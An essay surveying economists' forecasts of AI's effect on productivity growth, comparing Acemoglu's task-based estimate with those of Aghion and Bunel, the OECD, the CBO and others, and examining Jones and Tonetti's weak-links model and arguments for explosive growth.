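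AI also needs electricity and chips every time someone uses it. If demand outruns supply, the price rises and the less valuable uses have to wait. Building more power stations can be slow for reasons unrelated to engineering. In 1954 people dreamed of nuclear power "too cheap to meter", but its share of the world's energy has not grown since the 1990s. Chips can be scarce for political reasons too. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if US rules cut off its remaining access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Better AI can need less computing for each task, but it also gives people more reasons to use it, so the shortage could ease or worsen.

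Governments have also begun to limit the release of models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Delays of a few weeks are short compared with the years a hospital may need to change how it works. Longer or repeated delays would matter more, and they become more likely as models get more dangerous.

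Narayanan and Kapoor don't welcome this obstacle, although it would help their forecast come true. They argue against what they call extraordinary interventions, such as restrictions on what AI companies can release, because these cut off everyone's useful access to AI to stop a few people from misusing it (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). They are more comfortable with voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

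### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

Earlier technologies couldn't help anyone install them. A factory owner who bought an electric motor still had to work out where to put it. AI might be able to study a firm's work, connect its software, write the instructions and train the staff. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas people had to rearrange the job around past technologies.

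Some of this is already plausible. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. But they accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

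The long prompt illustrates a difficulty with integration. Agents can make software very cheap to build, but someone still has to decide what it should do. AI could draft a law firm's new rules on liability and fees in minutes, but the partners could still take months to agree on them.

A firm might avoid most of this if an AI worker could start the way a new employee does, because adding one would then be about as easy as hiring a person. A new employee doesn't need the firm to redesign its computer systems. She gets an email account and a manager, asks questions when she is stuck and learns the unwritten rules as she goes. Unlike people, AI workers could also be copied. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that Google could one day make a million copies of AI equivalents of its star engineers, including their judgment and tacit knowledge. Knowledge that now takes years to pass between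 colleagues would then spread almost at once, at least within a company.

The comparison of AI with adding a million new workers to the economy is probably the best reply to the slow-adoption view, because it removes much of the need to reorganise. Moll and Imas are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but they reject the comparison and expect "long and variable lags". It is weakest where a job depends on responsibility. An AI lawyer can't hold a licence or lose it for negligence, as a human lawyer can, so a person has to take responsibility for its work and will want to check it. Checking limits how many AI workers each person can use, unless insurers or the law offer some other way to cover mistakes.

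Competition could push firms to solve these problems faster. If one firm reviews leases with AI at a tenth of the price, its rivals have to follow or lose their clients. New firms can go further, since they have no old processes to dismantle or middle managers to persuade. Countries with few regulations could pull ahead of stricter ones. Some firms may break the rules, as Uber successfully did with taxi laws, but a lax attitude to safety helped to ruin Uber's self-driving unit.

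The pressure also depends on firms knowing what their rivals are doing. According to an article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, firms with an outdated picture of automation in their industry may invest too little in it. Much of the economy also faces little such competition. A startup can't take customers from air traffic control or the FDA, and it would struggle to replace a public school system. Cowen expects these slow sectors to become a larger share of the economy as AI makes the others more efficient.

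Capable AI should therefore reduce the time firms spend building products, connecting software and training people. It should do much less to reduce delays caused by liability, licensing and people who can block adoption. If most of the delay comes from building, connecting and training, diffusion could take a few years instead of decades, especially in software, finance and other lightly regulated office work. Hospitals, schools and government agencies would still take longer.

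### Large effects in the end

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a very big deal, and they consider their expectations for its effect on work to be at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. They describe a world in which a growing share of people's jobs consists of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control, and they don't try to predict what comes after it. They don't give a growth figure, so the 1 to 2 points in the diffusion-limited scenario are not their estimate.

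Kapoor and Narayanan point out that misuse of AI can spread much faster than its economic benefits, because an attacker can cause harm with a new model without first reorganising a company. Some critics accept their economic argument but object to the rest. For instance, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, rejects the word "normal" but thinks Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

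The argument attributes the delay to factors outside the models, so news about the models does little to test it. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to count that as support for their view, and said a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. Because the parts of their view depend on one another, they expect that if it is wrong, it will be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

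## Estimates of a modest boost, and what they assume

Most published figures for a modest boost come from economists who estimate how much work AI will take on and how much it will save, then multiply the two. Many use Acemoglu's method with different numbers.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In April 2024, Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on TFP over ten years by multiplying four numbers, much as the *m* × *d* × *a* formula does.

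He began with the share of the economy's tasks that are "exposed", meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. He put it at about 20 percent, based on ratings of US jobs that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.

Even when AI can do a task, it may cost more than a person. Svanberg and colleagues found that at early-2024 costs, computer vision (software that interprets images) would be cost-effective for US firms in only 23 percent of vision tasks. Acemoglu applied that figure to all exposed tasks, which he put at 20 percent of the economy's tasks, and estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of the total (0.20 × 0.23) within ten years.

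He assumed that AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of those tasks. Aghion and Bunel (2024) explain in *AI and Growth* that this is the average of two trials, one with professional writers (40 percent) and one with customer service staff (14 percent). Labour accounts for 57 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 15 percent.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

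Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives his estimate of the GDP gain as 1 to 1.5 percent in total.

Acemoglu thinks 0.71 percent is probably too high, because the trials tested easy tasks. An easy task, such as answering a customer's question about a late parcel, has an answer that someone can check. Advising a client on whether to sign a lease is harder, because the answer depends on her plans and on much that isn't in the file, and nobody may ever find out if the advice was right. He expects AI to save less on hard tasks like this, which lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

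### What the other estimates change

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of economic policy. It keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent but doubles the exposed share from 20 to 40 percent. Both shares come from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into bands and scored each band, with 0.5 for tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 percent. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean exactly half of the task and left that band out. Arnon counts those tasks at 70 percent, the middle of the band, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between the two shares.

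Arnon also assumes that the labour saving grows from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and adds a term for the pace of adoption. This pace is based on earlier workplace technologies, which reached 40 to 50 percent of workers within about ten years and then spread more slowly. Under these assumptions, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 points in 2030 and about 0.2 points at its peak in 2032. TFP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

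Aghion and Bunel raise three of Acemoglu's four numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's. The exposed share triples because they use a study that rates the abilities a job needs instead of its tasks. The profitable share roughly doubles because they expect computing to get 22 percent cheaper each year. The saving rises by about half, partly because they include a trial with programmers that Acemoglu left out as too narrow. With the lowest and highest inputs they find plausible, the result ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 points. The tripling has the largest effect but is also the least certain step, because the study doesn't measure the exposed tasks' share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that it is similar to the exposed tasks' share of all tasks.

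They also compare AI with earlier technologies. If its effect matches that of electricity in 1920s Europe, it adds 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, and if it matches that of the US digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it adds 0.8. A gain in TFP eventually raises labour productivity by about one and a half times as much, because it leads to more investment. Their 0.68 points of TFP therefore correspond to about 1 point of labour productivity, between the two historical figures.

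*Miracle or Myth* (2024), by the OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, estimates the gain industry by industry. It assumes, roughly, that AI can help with 30 percent of tasks, that firms will profitably use it for a fifth of those, and that it will cut costs by 30 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.18 points of TFP a year. The main estimates also include the savings to other industries when one industry's products get cheaper, and come to 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the same economists, models 65 US industries and puts the gain at up to 0.9 points.

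In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) study the G7, a group of seven large rich economies. They estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries like the United States and Britain, which have large finance and software sectors. The estimated gains in several of the other countries are up to 50% smaller. The 0.4 to 1.3 range comes from three scenarios, which a policy brief by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) describes as slow, medium and fast adoption.

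Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, bases his estimate on past investment in software, data and other intangible assets instead of task ratings. According to the notice for a talk he gave at MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, his central estimate is that AI would add up to 1 percentage point to annual labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

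*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises the two highest estimates in this group, both from the first half of 2023. One is from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs, who estimated that AI could take over up to a quarter of current work and raise US productivity by about 15 percent over ten years, or just under 1.5 points a year. Those ten years begin only after businesses have widely adopted AI. Briggs and Kodnani found that in past booms, wide adoption took about twenty years from the original breakthrough, by which time roughly half of businesses were using the technology.

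The forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, described earlier, combines a level effect of 18 percent over ten years with a growth effect of 1 percentage point a year from faster innovation. Together with ordinary growth of 1.5 percent a year, these effects would nearly double output in twenty years.

The main official US estimate from 2026 is much closer to Acemoglu's. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumes that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the business sector. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as generative AI spreads, and Bove (2026) reports that the agency expects AI to make output 1 percent higher by 2036. The CBO lists AI as one of the main uncertainties in its forecast. Its former director Douglas Elmendorf told Columbia Gorge News that he would assume a bigger boost.

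| Estimate | Date | TFP, points a year | Labour productivity, points a year | Period | Assumed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 | – | 10 years | 23% of exposed tasks |
| CBO | February 2026 | 0.1 | – | To 2036 | Gradually wider use |
| Arnon | September 2025 | 0.15 | – | To 2035 | Similar to earlier workplace technologies |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 10 years | About a fifth of exposed tasks |
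| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | 2025 | – | 0.4 to 1.3 (US, UK) | 10 years | Slow, medium or fast |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks | June 2024 | 0.68 | – | 10 years | 50% of exposed tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, history | June 2024 | – | 0.8 to 1.3 | 10 years | Similar to electricity or digital technology |
| Briggs and Kodnani | March 2023 | – | Just under 1.5 | 10 years after wide adoption | About half of businesses before the boost starts |
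| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | – | 1.7, plus 1 from innovation | 10 years, then 1 point continues | All cognitive work within 10 years |

These estimates are less independent than they look. Acemoglu and Arnon both use the 23 percent figure from the computer vision study, and so does a 2025 estimate for Europe by Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published a model that assumes AI adds 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and Baily and his co-authors for that figure.

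### Few tasks, small savings or slow adoption

An estimate can be low because AI helps with few tasks, because it saves little on each one, or because firms are slow to use it. Only the last of these reasons fits the diffusion-limited scenario.

One way to check whether a low estimate depends on slow adoption is to recalculate it with complete adoption. If firms used AI for every exposed task in Acemoglu's calculation, instead of 23 percent of them, TFP would be about 3.1 percent higher after ten years, a boost of 0.3 percentage points a year. His estimate would stay low even without any delay in adoption, because he expects AI to help with few tasks and to save a modest amount on each.

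Arnon's estimate includes slow adoption, with less than half of the 3.7 percent gain projected for 2075 arriving by 2035. But even if the full gain came within ten years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

In the forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, the 18 percent gain would shrink to 4.5 percent, or about 0.4 points a year, if people used AI for only a quarter of cognitive work after ten years. Three quarters of the gain would then still be to come, which would not be the case if growth were low because AI was weak.

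Several estimates fall between 1 and 2 points a year, the range of the diffusion-limited scenario. They mostly reach that range by assuming that moderately useful AI spreads widely. Briggs and Kodnani count the boost only from the point when businesses have adopted AI, and Baily and his co-authors assume that every cognitive worker will use it within a decade. The diffusion-limited scenario assumes nearly the opposite, so these forecasts are poor evidence for it even though the growth rates match.

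These models don't always clearly separate what AI can do from how widely it is adopted. For example, Misch and colleagues estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains from AI by more than 30 percent. They model this legal obstacle by halving AI's assumed capabilities in the tasks that regulation affects.

### One shock or many

Cunningham objects that most of these forecasts treat AI as a one-time shock. They estimate how much AI of roughly the current standard would raise the level of output, and make little allowance for models that keep getting better.

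These estimates largely assume that AI's capabilities stay fixed. Acemoglu keeps the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20 percent for the whole decade. Briggs and Kodnani assume that AI can do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. Baily and his co-authors assume a single gain of 30 percent for cognitive workers, and their extra percentage point of growth comes from more productive researchers and other cognitive workers, not from better AI.

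The objection is weaker for two of the others. Aghion and Bunel criticise Acemoglu for holding the 23 percent constant, which amounts to assuming that AI gets no cheaper in ten years. Their own estimate allows for falling costs, but not for AI learning new tasks. Arnon allows for better AI by having the labour saving rise from 25 to 40 percent over decades, though this is slow compared with recent progress.

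As a rough illustration of continued progress, suppose each year's new models made it profitable to use AI for another 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks, as much as Acemoglu allows for a whole decade. With his estimate of the cost savings per task, TFP growth would rise by 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.07, and labour productivity growth by about 1 point. That is the bottom of the diffusion-limited range and still far from explosive growth. This boost couldn't last much more than twenty years, because AI would by then be in use for every task. After that, growth would stay higher only if AI kept getting cheaper or better at work it already did.

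The estimates leave out other things AI might do. Arnon's estimate omits new products, new kinds of work and any effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but excludes the channels that matter most. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call 0.68 points a lower bound because it doesn't count AI's help in producing ideas. But Aghion and Bunel also say their figure could be too high, because a few large firms control much of the data and computing power and could keep out new competitors.

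### Which inputs are out of date

Much of the evidence behind these forecasts comes from early models. The writers in one of Acemoglu's two trials used ChatGPT-3.5, and the task ratings date from 2023. The two most optimistic forecasts appeared within about six months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the stronger models that came later do not explain their high figures.

Acemoglu's estimate that 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI now looks too low. It was meant to cover everything that AI could do, yet the share of tasks affected was already 14 percent in mid-2026 by Korinek and colleagues' measure, which counts only what people were using one company's AI for.

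The 23 percent figure is also out of date. It reflects the cost of computer vision in early 2024, and at the 22 percent annual decline that Aghion and Bunel use, computing costs would have roughly halved by the end of 2026. The figure may never have applied to language models, since they do different work from vision systems.

Acemoglu's estimate of the saving on each task has held up better. Korinek and colleagues' current range for *a*, 0.30 to 0.45, means a cost cut of 26 to 36 percent, which includes Acemoglu's 27 percent. Estimates based on people's conversations with AI are much higher. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the two approaches, says that Anthropic used Claude data to estimate a boost of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. But people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well, and a conversation doesn't show how long they spend checking the answer.

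Adoption seems to be ahead of Arnon's path, which implies that AI had raised TFP by less than 0.1 percent by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply a gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, between a third and just over half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. But that range comes from a formula, and nobody has measured the gain directly in the productivity statistics.

Acemoglu has barely changed his view. In June 2026 he put the ten-year TFP gain at roughly 0.55 percent and the share of tasks that firms would profitably automate at about 5 percent. In an interview that May, he cited the lack of clear evidence that AI has affected employment or layoffs, according to Digital Today. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that he had also told an audience in Toronto that widespread automation would not come in the next few years.

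His main reply is still that AI does badly at hard tasks. That is a good reason to distrust gains measured in call centres and writing trials, but it isn't enough to justify an estimate near 0.07 points a year, because his own adjustment for hard tasks lowers the total by only a quarter. If the exposed and profitable shares were as high as Aghion and Bunel think, his figure for savings would still give about 0.35 points a year after the same reduction.

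He has a stronger argument for why few tasks will be worth automating. He told Lichtenberg that current models fail in too many parts of real work, and that very large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as versatile as a person), which he doubts is near. But he also considers AI agents one of the factors that will determine how AI affects the economy. If they learn to handle work that depends heavily on context, his estimate will be too low by his own reasoning.

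## The case that remaining human tasks hold back growth

Suppose every firm adopted AI without delay for everything AI could do well. Growth could still be moderate if the economy depended on the remaining work and people had to do it at the old pace. This is the weak-links view of the Stanford economist Charles Jones.

### Weak links

In economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory of production, the most fragile or hardest-to-replace part of a complicated process limits how fast the whole process can go, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Kremer modeled the theory on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched in record cold in 1986. The O-rings, rubber seals between sections of its booster rockets, had become brittle and leaked, which destroyed the shuttle although almost everything else on it worked.

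Jones calls these parts weak links. To sell a phone, a company has to design it, manufacture it, market it and get it into shops, and a brilliant design earns little if the factory can't build it. Making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong may therefore bring only modest gains.

Computers are his main example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times more productive. The calculations are almost instant, but people still have to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Weak links can also make harm arrive sooner than benefits, since an attacker who uses AI to break one essential link, such as the financial system, could do a lot of damage.

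### What happens when some tasks become free

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how much people shift towards a task when it gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, which means that a 10 percent price cut leads people to use about 5 percent more of the task. If σ were 0.2, the same cut would lead people to use only about 2 percent more. When σ is below one, spending on a task falls as it gets cheaper, and no amount of one task can make up for the absence of another.

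For an economy with two tasks, the standard production function is:

Y = (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are how much of each task is done, and α₁ and α₂ are the tasks' weights. At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂. Suppose both weights are one half and each task starts at 1, so output is also 1. If AI increases the first task tenfold, 1/Y falls to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and output rises by 82 percent. If AI makes the first task infinitely plentiful, output only doubles, because the second task hasn't changed.

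The same reasoning gives a general formula. Each task's share of the total in the bracket equals its share of costs, *s*. When a task becomes free and unlimited, its term drops to zero, leaving 1 − *s* of the total. Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that output then rises by the factor (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Exponent, σ/(1 − σ) | Software free (*s* = 2%) | A third of inputs free | Half of inputs free |
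|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | 1 | +2% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | 3 | +6% | +238% | +700% |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5. Jones uses that figure in his talks. At the lower values of σ that he and Christopher Tonetti prefer for their simulations, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

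His best-known figure is larger, a 19 percent rise in GDP if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs. Conversable Economist reports this estimate from his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The formula gives 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2, the value that the blog Bayesian Investor attributes to the latest version of his work with Tonetti. At σ = 0.5, replacing the same labour would double output.

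Their March 2026 draft reaches almost the same number by another route. Jones and Tonetti assume there that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP and that σ is 0.3. (They print the result as 18 percent, but the formula gives 19.)

If the 19 percent gain were spread over ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth. That is within the range of the diffusion-limited scenario, even though everyone would be using AI. A doubling over ten years would add about 7 points a year.

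The formula also keeps the people and machines on the remaining tasks unchanged, so the workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. In the March calculation, they make up half of all labour. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of 48 percent instead of 19. The 48 percent figure comes from a separate calculation, not from the paper. Few accountants could retrain as electricians within a year, so the lower figure may be about right at first, but it looks too low over a decade or two.

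### How well anyone knows σ

No one has directly measured how well the tasks that AI can do substitute for the tasks that it can't, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a 2022 review of this literature, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms may hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

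That is a fair argument for a value of σ below one, but it doesn't show which value is right. If half of all inputs became free, output would rise by 35 percent at σ = 0.3 and about fivefold at σ = 0.7, and both values come from published estimates. Those estimates are based on ordinary changes in wages and prices, but the formula applies them to a price of zero. People may find uses for unlimited cheap analysis that nobody would consider at today's prices.

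The history of computing gives some independent support for a low σ. Computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, the share should have risen as computing got cheaper.

Estimates based on recent AI use are just as sensitive to σ. According to The Scaffold's *The Work That Remains*, the top of Anthropic's range, 1.8 points a year, assumes that the gains on separate tasks simply add up, and it falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points if σ is 0.5. Anthropic assumed that value of σ and calculated what would follow, so the result doesn't confirm the O-ring theory, although the newsletter calls it the first large-scale confirmation.

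### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the same force in the 1960s, looking at whole industries instead of tasks. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did in his day, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or they would leave for better-paid work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people don't cut back much on services that become more expensive, these take up a growing share of spending, and the economy's growth rate falls towards theirs.

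Suppose half of an economy improves by 10 percent a year and the other half by 0.5 percent, with σ = 0.5 between them. Growth starts at about 5.3 percent a year. After twenty years, the fast half receives 28 percent of spending and growth is 3.1 percent. After forty years, growth is 1.7 percent, even though each half is still improving at its original rate.

The cost disease benefits people who do work in which productivity grows slowly. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Jones says this is because radiologists do more than read scans. Automating three quarters of a job can raise its pay, because the remaining quarter becomes the scarce part. If AI can do the whole job, as it may for Uber drivers, pay falls.

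### Automation since 1950

Machines kept taking over human tasks during the 150 years in which US growth stayed near 2 percent, so Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, firms assign each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving while the person mostly doesn't.

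To estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period. It then estimated what percentage of each task machines were doing at ten-year intervals, and they averaged the answers. For private business as a whole, the automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

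Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The printed instructions also need correcting, because the ones for car manufacturing mistakenly refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task.

They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. On that assumption, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so this gap accounts for about 1.3 points of annual TFP growth (0.35 × 3.6). Everything else subtracts about 0.1 points, which brings the total close to the 1.2 percent in the US statistics.

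Next they ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950, so that machines kept getting better at the third of tasks they already did but never took on new ones. They find that 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. The automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in the machines would hardly have mattered. This is a useful correction to the calculations about free software, which also hold fixed the list of tasks that machines do, even though most past growth came from adding to that list.

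The 87 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions, though. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which means that TFP would have fallen without automation. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the minimum contribution of automation shrinks to almost nothing. The estimates also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between the improvement rates of machines and people at 5 points or more, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes only around half of past growth to automation.

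### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. A fixed fraction of that output pays for more research. Each round speeds up the next, but the remaining human tasks slow the loop down.

In one simulation, machines keep improving at the historical pace for private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. By 2060, people are 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant.

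The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, outpacing people by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth keeps accelerating until the model breaks down. The dates are not a forecast, because the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the usual US rate. The figures changed again in Jones's slides from May 2026, where growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent.

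Long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest several that seem likely to need people for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia during a confused night, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate business deal. If 5 percent of tasks stayed human forever and the rest became free, output would be about 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3. Output would then grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining 5 percent.

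Even in the slow simulation, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. But for the next 75 years, growth in that simulation looks the same whether people permanently keep 3 percent of tasks or none. Decades of moderate growth would therefore not prove that human tasks permanently limit it.

### Could AI remove the weak links?

In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Removing bottlenecks would be profitable, but schools and hospitals have offered that incentive for decades, and it hasn't been enough to make them cheaper. Better-aimed research should speed up automation where the obstacle is technical, but it would do less for a business deal in which each side wants to meet the other.

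Coey also suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, because slow growth in human labour is the main drag in the model. But an AI worker that can do a task already counts as a machine in Jones and Tonetti's equations, and firms can already buy more machines. A separate stock would change the result only if AI workers could do tasks that the model's machines do badly. A million AI lawyers, for instance, would make contract review almost free but wouldn't help with the kindergarten class.

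Coey's point about the parameters is stronger. Jones and Tonetti use a formula from earlier work in which each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Coey thinks AI could lower that number by helping scientists search and combine what others have already discovered. If it were four instead of eight and nothing else changed, the slow simulation would also end in an explosion. But by the paper's rough formula for the timing, the explosion would still be more than a century away. A change in how research works would have to be very large, or come with much faster automation, to matter by 2040.

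The model also assumes that better machines never make people better at human tasks. But people often work with AI on a task. A negotiator, for example, might rehearse the other side's arguments with a chatbot. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by 0.5 percent a year, a number they chose by introspection. If AI helped people improve by 3 percent a year instead, growth could stay near 3 percent even if some tasks were never automated. It's hard to see how a nurse could comfort patients 3 percent faster every year, but people could probably improve that quickly at many other tasks.

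The blogger Bayesian Investor disagrees more fundamentally, about timing. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. At the historical pace, machines would take about forty years to take over half of the remaining human tasks. The blogger instead expects AI and robots to outperform people at every task that growth requires by about 2030, leading to growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Some tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as professional sport, may not be needed for growth.

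If the blogger is right about robots, the slow simulation is irrelevant, because the human tasks that slow its growth would no longer exist. But the evidence for the blogger's date is thin. It consists partly of the research group METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which mostly cover software work. Applying the trend in those measurements to physical work assumes that robots will learn as quickly as coding agents have, and that factories can build enough robots within a few years.

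The value of σ still matters once the weak links are no longer human, although the blogger argues otherwise. Data centres and robots need energy, metals and land, and AI can't create more land. If production can't easily do without these inputs, they become the new weak links, and σ determines how much they hold back growth. The blogger does expect energy to limit growth after 2030, but at a much higher rate than human labour would allow.

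## The case for much faster growth

The case for much faster growth starts from the possibility that AI and robots could do every job that people do. Tasks that need people hold back growth only because an economy can't produce more people at will. A haulage company can spend its profits on more lorries, but investment can't produce an experienced nurse within a few months. If machines could do these tasks too, firms could expand their workforce by buying machines, just as they buy lorries.

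*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth of at least 30 percent a year. Such growth could come from investment in AI workers, a burst of automation within a few years, or AI that does research.

### Workers that firms can build

Suppose that output depends on workers, *L*, and machines, *K*:

Y = L^0.7 × K^0.3

If the economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 23 percent. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 23 percent, so investment buys less growth each time. If the economy can double its AI workers too, output doubles, and the next doubling takes the same share of output as the last one.

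That gives fast, steady growth. Growth accelerates once we account for new ideas, because a larger workforce includes more researchers. 2020 estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Each worker then produces more, which leaves more to invest, and the next doubling takes less time. The example below assumes that the first doubling takes ten years and that additional researchers produce new ideas immediately.

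| | Output with more machines | Output with more machines and AI workers | Output with new ideas as well | Years this doubling takes with new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| First doubling | 123 | 200 | 250 | 10 |
| Second doubling | 152 | 400 | 623 | 8 |
| Third doubling | 187 | 800 | 1,556 | 6.4 |

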